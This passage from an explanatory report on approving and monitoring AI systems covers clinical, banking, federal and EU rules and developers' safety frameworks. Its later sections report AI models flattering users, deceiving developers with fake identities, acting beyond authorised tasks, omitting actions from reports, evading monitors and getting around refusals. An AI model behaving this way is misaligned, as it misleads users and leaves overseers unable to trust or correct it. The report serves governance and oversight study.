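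Physicians may also agree with a prescription that is wrong. They see the AI's prescription when they review it, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed two-thirds of faulty drafts in similar circumstances. A stronger test would have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. Independence is also a concern because one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is the company's chief medical adviser, though outside dermatologists and other physicians reviewed the design before launch.

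The two accounts differ on how often physicians check the later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The company's post describes reviews at least weekly, then a 10 per cent sample each month. An error could go unnoticed for a few days or several weeks, depending on which account is correct. Sampling is also slow to find rare errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was dangerous, a 10 per cent sample would include the dangerous one about once every ten months. Physicians also review every side effect, which helps only after a patient has had one.

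The state's permission removes a legal obstacle but is not a finding that the system is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expressly rules out any endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. Somebody at the company therefore still has to accept the residual risk.

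### What should reopen an approval

Under the acne agreement, which lasts 12 months, the company can use its exemption only as its proposal describes, and any change needs the written consent of all parties. The housing office can use similar terms and list the events that end or suspend its approval.

| Event | Why the evidence may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Errors may become more common or move to other kinds of letter | The full test on new enquiries |
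| The rules or other sources change | The folder may contain both versions | A trial on a copy of the system, then a smaller test once the rules are in force |
| Another team starts using the assistant | Its enquiries and its checking may differ | The intended use, the sample and the planted-error test |
| Monitoring finds too many errors | The estimates may have been wrong | The search for a cause, at reduced volume or with the assistant switched off |

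Gomez and colleagues expect evidence about a model to go out of date fastest and evidence about who may approve or stop a system to stay current longest. The office might therefore retest the assistant every quarter but review its approval procedure once a year.

Small adjustments can matter as much as a new model. Physicians thought Doctronic's AI was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew, and the company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. This may well help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a physician, so the old agreement rate wouldn't cover them.

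A monitoring trigger also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose an expert rechecks 500 of the assistant's 5,000 letters each month, after they have gone out. If ten of the 5,000 contain an old rule, she will find one on average, and if 40 do, she will find four. If the approval is reopened whenever she finds three or more, the lower rate would cause a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months, and the higher rate would be detected in about 76 per cent. A threshold of four would cause fewer false alarms but would miss the higher rate in more than 40 per cent of months.

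### When monitoring cannot see the errors

A monitoring trigger is useful only if the monitoring can detect the failure. In Boston and colleagues' auditing test, the monitors couldn't tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. The team made 120 sets of synthetic documents, 100 of which contained one planted error each, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. They also ran a clean version of each of those 100 sets, for 220 runs in total.

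Rules based on FMEA severity classes sent more than 97 per cent of the 10,453 findings to automatic tracking, leaving 243 for people to read. But 220 of those came from a fault in the test. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so every run appeared to be missing ten documents. Only the other 23 findings could have led an investigator to a problem in the AI system.

The planted errors stayed hidden because the system treated every document as an invoice and its comparison tool received no other documents to compare. The monitors were still useful for diagnosis because they identified the wrong use of the invoice format, which the developers would need to fix first. An approver should have sent this system back, even if she received very few findings.

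The 97 per cent therefore measures how much reading the rules saved, not how accurately they sorted errors. The rules used only the severity already suggested for each monitor, without considering how likely a problem was or how many people it might affect. The study also covered only one system with known defects. Boston and colleagues expect monitoring to detect individual errors once developers have repaired such defects, but they haven't yet tested this.

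The housing office can test whether its monitoring works before relying on it. Each month, a colleague can add ten test letters that contain old rules to the 500 that the expert rechecks, without telling her which they are. If she finds only four of the ten, a month in which she found one real error probably had two or three in the sample, and the office should lower its trigger or improve the recheck.

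## How hospitals, banks, public bodies and AI developers decide

The housing office chose its own limits, records and approver. Hospitals and government agencies have less freedom, because other bodies set rules for how they decide. AI developers write most of their own rules and also judge whether they have followed them.

### Hospitals in England

Two standards cover the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make the software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the first versions date from 2009 and the current ones from 2018, before language models were sold to hospitals.

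The maker and the hospital each appoint a **clinical safety officer**, a registered clinician with training in risk management, to oversee the review. Their main record is the **hazard log**, which resembles an FMEA worksheet. Suppose a company sells a tool that summarises patients' records, and the tool sometimes describes a moderate heart condition as severe. The company enters this hazard in its log, rates it (often on the five-level clinical scale described earlier) and records what it did about it. A hospital that buys the tool keeps its own log because some hazards arise only there, such as a records system that cuts off the last line of every summary.

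The maker and the hospital then each write a safety case based on their log. The hospital's senior management authorises use and accepts the risk.

The maker's documents have to be good enough for the hospital to use in its own assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers in one of its assurance schemes to provide a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers. A supplier that passes the whole assessment gets a Clinical Authority to Release from NHS England's Clinical Safety Group. This certificate covers only the maker's side, so the hospital still has to assess its own use of the system.

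The consequences for a hospital that skips its assessment are less clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes the work as legally required. But the review describes a weaker duty for health and care bodies to "have regard to" the standards. In English law, this generally means they must consider the standards and have a good reason for departing from them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards.

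NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with makers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. Every group identified important gaps in the standards, including in how they cover AI governance and how complex systems interact. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

All the groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, as expected from people whose jobs involve applying them. Their criticism is more informative because they know where the standards fail in practice. One difficulty is that the standards date from when makers usually designed, built and delivered software in a single sequence. Makers now change it in short cycles, and a supplier can replace the language model inside a product without changing anything the hospital sees.

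A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the survey asked whether the two standards should cover medical devices and whether other standards should replace them. After the consultation, NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses with its proposed approach. The 2018 versions apply until NHS England revises them, so a hospital buying an AI tool now has to fill the gaps itself. It could start by requiring notice of every model change and adding a row for each to the hazard log.

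### Banks in the United States

From 2011, US regulators expected banks to manage "model risk", which includes harm from wrong models and from the misuse of correct ones. Banks were supposed to have models challenged by people who had not built them, and to keep an inventory of the models they used.

On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced that guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), summarises the new version. The new guidance covers how banks develop, use, validate and monitor models, who is responsible for them, and how to handle models bought from suppliers. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

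The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or operates unsafely. Each bank decides who reviews a model, what the reviewers write down and who approves it, and the guidance doesn't stop a bank from using a model nobody has approved.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, but not a language model that drafts the letter refusing the loan. The letter could give the wrong reason for the refusal even if the estimate was right.

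Banks have to decide about language models now, although there is a reasonable argument for waiting to write detailed rules, since rules written in 2026 could be out of date within a year. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but the count starts before ChatGPT existed, so the 2021 figure was probably very small.

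The regulators said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The request would only gather views, and any new guidance would come later. Meanwhile, a bank can apply the same principles to its language models. Independent staff would need to test the drafts as well as the model, because a model that writes acceptable marketing could still write unacceptable refusals.

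### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have firmer rules than banks. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to comply with minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety.

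Before launch, an agency must test how the system will perform in real use. If the supplier won't share the model or its data, the agency can query the system and examine the outputs, as the housing office did with its 600 drafts. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, possible effects on people and the plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews it, and the assessment records who accepts the risk.

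An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system for that purpose. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk to people or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must track these waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget.

Unlike the bank guidance, the memorandum makes someone answerable for each decision. Its weakness is that the reviewer, the person who accepts the risk and the officer who can grant a waiver may all work for the agency that wants the system.

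These rules don't bind a city housing office, but they show how much a system's classification depends on its intended use. Software that drafts letters explaining decisions caseworkers have already made might not count as high-impact, but the same software almost certainly would if caseworkers relied on its drafts to decide claims.

### Makers of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the maker. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. They must identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall, so a system can fail if its combined risk is too high, even when each individual risk is acceptable.

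The Act requires makers to test the system before they sell it, against measures and probability thresholds they have already defined. The housing office took the same precaution when it set a limit of 40 out-of-date letters before its final test. However, the Act lets makers choose the thresholds, and they could choose lenient ones.

For most uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, makers assess their own systems. They write technical documentation, keep it for ten years and sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Some systems, including certain biometric ones, need an assessment by an independent body. A maker can't lawfully sell a high-risk system without completing the process. Breaches can lead to fines, and for a large company the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

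None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU's amendments this year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. An office that buys a system before the duties apply can still ask the supplier for draft documentation, and should ask especially for the thresholds and when the supplier set them.

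### AI developers' rules for severe harm

New laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety procedures and report on their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice. Under these rules, the company still decides whether to release a model.

For the most serious dangers, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure with two reports, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards and the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews them and can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts the risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

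The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and raise concerns, but the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The housing office avoided this conflict of interest by not letting its project manager approve the assistant.

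The other large developers have similar procedures. The table uses frameworks that Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published in 2025, and the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer | Main record | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A safety evaluation report | Senior leadership |
| Anthropic | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
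| Google DeepMind | A safety case for each danger level the model has reached | A corporate governance body |
| Microsoft | Assessments before and after safeguards, with a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive or a person he designates |

Microsoft's framework comes closest to weighing benefits against harms, because it requires the recommendation to include an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. None of these procedures gives anyone outside the company the final decision.

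If the model fails, the company usually withholds it until the safeguards improve. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and when it accepts a risk, it records why and what could later invalidate that reasoning. The housing office likewise lists the events that would reopen its approval.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, announce the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions help, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

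These procedures cover very few of the failures that reviewers ordinarily consider. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that gave every rent-support tenant the wrong income limit would fall far below both thresholds.

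### How developers examine ordinary outputs

Developers examine ordinary failures mostly in separate tests, which they summarise when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers factual errors, health advice, conversations with teenagers, emotional reliance and needless refusals, as well as whether the model deceives users or exceeds its instructions. Some of its results compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

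| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions for clinicians, score adjusted for length | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Unintended harm in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get around a refusal from a second AI that checks commands | 5% | 0% |

Higher is better in the first row and lower is better in the others. OpenAI adjusts the health score for length because a long answer can satisfy more of the marking criteria without being more useful. It tests for factual errors using conversations in which people had reported a mistake, and checks both for any error and for the reported one.

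A buyer could easily copy one of OpenAI's tests for overconfidence. OpenAI gives the model a task that needs a web search, turns off the search tool and checks whether the answer states that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The housing office could remove the current rules from the assistant's folder and count how many drafts still state an income limit.

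A buyer should not copy these percentages into the occurrence column of its worksheet. OpenAI chose difficult cases for many of the tests and warns that the results don't show how often the failures happen in normal use. The results are better evidence of whether a new model has improved on the old one. OpenAI also misconfigured the health test and corrected the scores 19 days after release.

Other developers check for overlapping sets of ordinary failures. Google's model cards have reported on tone and unjustified refusals, and Anthropic's have covered political even-handedness and flattery. Amazon publishes service cards that describe intended uses and discuss fairness and accuracy. Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* comes closest to a failure-mode review because it starts from an impact assessment of a particular system. Its three fairness goals cover quality of service, the allocation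 of resources and opportunities, and stereotyping, much like the three forms of bias the housing office checked for. It also tells designers to consider that people may rely too much on outputs.

### OpenAI releases and withdraws a flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI reported the following week that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

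Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations on the update, had experienced staff try it, and gave it to a small share of users. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

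User approval was an especially poor measure here because it had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like flattery, so a trial based on whether they liked the answers could easily favour the more flattering model.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the release, but the review had no equivalent of a worksheet row with a test and a limit. A row for "agrees with a user who plans to stop taking her medication" would have given testers a specific case to try, and would have been difficult to override with a popularity score.

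Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. This is a sensible correction, but someone must be willing to delay a popular product because a few colleagues feel uneasy.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it would be available in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and do more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels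 of deception and did more than people asked without checking with them.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that an AI model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported what it had done. The two failures are worse together. If an agent deletes files without permission and reports it, someone may be able to restore them, but the failure is much harder to detect if the agent leaves the deletion out of its report.

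Unlike the GPT-4o reviewers, OpenAI's staff had tests for the behaviour that worried them and an earlier model to compare with, and they acted before release. The decision had a commercial cost, since it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expects critics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

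In the housing office's terms, OpenAI sent the model back rather than refusing it for good. It planned to keep the same base model and work on the failures. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card includes a section on "Blocker Deception".

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and even if one company is careful, its competitors may use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This is true of a voluntary delay, but governments already stop companies from selling unsafe medicines. It is harder to tell whether a government could assess new models fast enough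 and well enough, and the GPT-6.1 case doesn't settle that.

### When a control is too weak for release

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A developer could also withhold models because a control is too weak. For example, a company that paused all general releases until its misuse filters improved would not resume them just because it had a better-behaved model.

This would be sound practice if the filters were the main safeguard against serious misuse, since each more capable model would otherwise rely on the same weak control. But "improved" needs a measurable definition, with limits on both the attacks the filters miss and the requests they needlessly refuse.

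### What outsiders cannot verify

Outsiders can't repeat the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra unless OpenAI gives them access. They can't check whether the model narrowly missed the standard or failed badly, or whether the company would have applied the same standard to a more profitable model. They also can't see the internal objections to models it did release. The public knows about the doubts over GPT-4o because OpenAI described them after the update had visibly gone wrong.

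Outside tests of a released model can give a different impression from the developer's own. OpenAI's card described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a UK AI Security Institute report, quoted by Jackson and released on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

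Both results may be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. GPT-6 Astra also often appeared to know it was in a simulation, although one of the institute's researchers replied that the model attacked even targets it had described as real. An outsider who had read only OpenAI's card would have known about the improvement but not these attacks.

Developers' evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts several of the main claims in OpenAI's system card for the model, but argues that some of the apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. A low count of suspicious reasoning could therefore mean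 that the model misbehaves less or that it reveals less. Readers can't tell which from the published percentages, and OpenAI is still investigating.

Claims about what happens inside OpenAI are harder still to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. Outsiders can't observe the training runs or the monitoring, so they mostly have to take these statements on trust.

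OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover work at a secure site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessments could reveal problems that a system card doesn't show, particularly if assessors can ask employees whether the official account matches what they saw. They would be stronger evidence if the assessors could also choose which decisions to examine and publish findings that OpenAI disputes.
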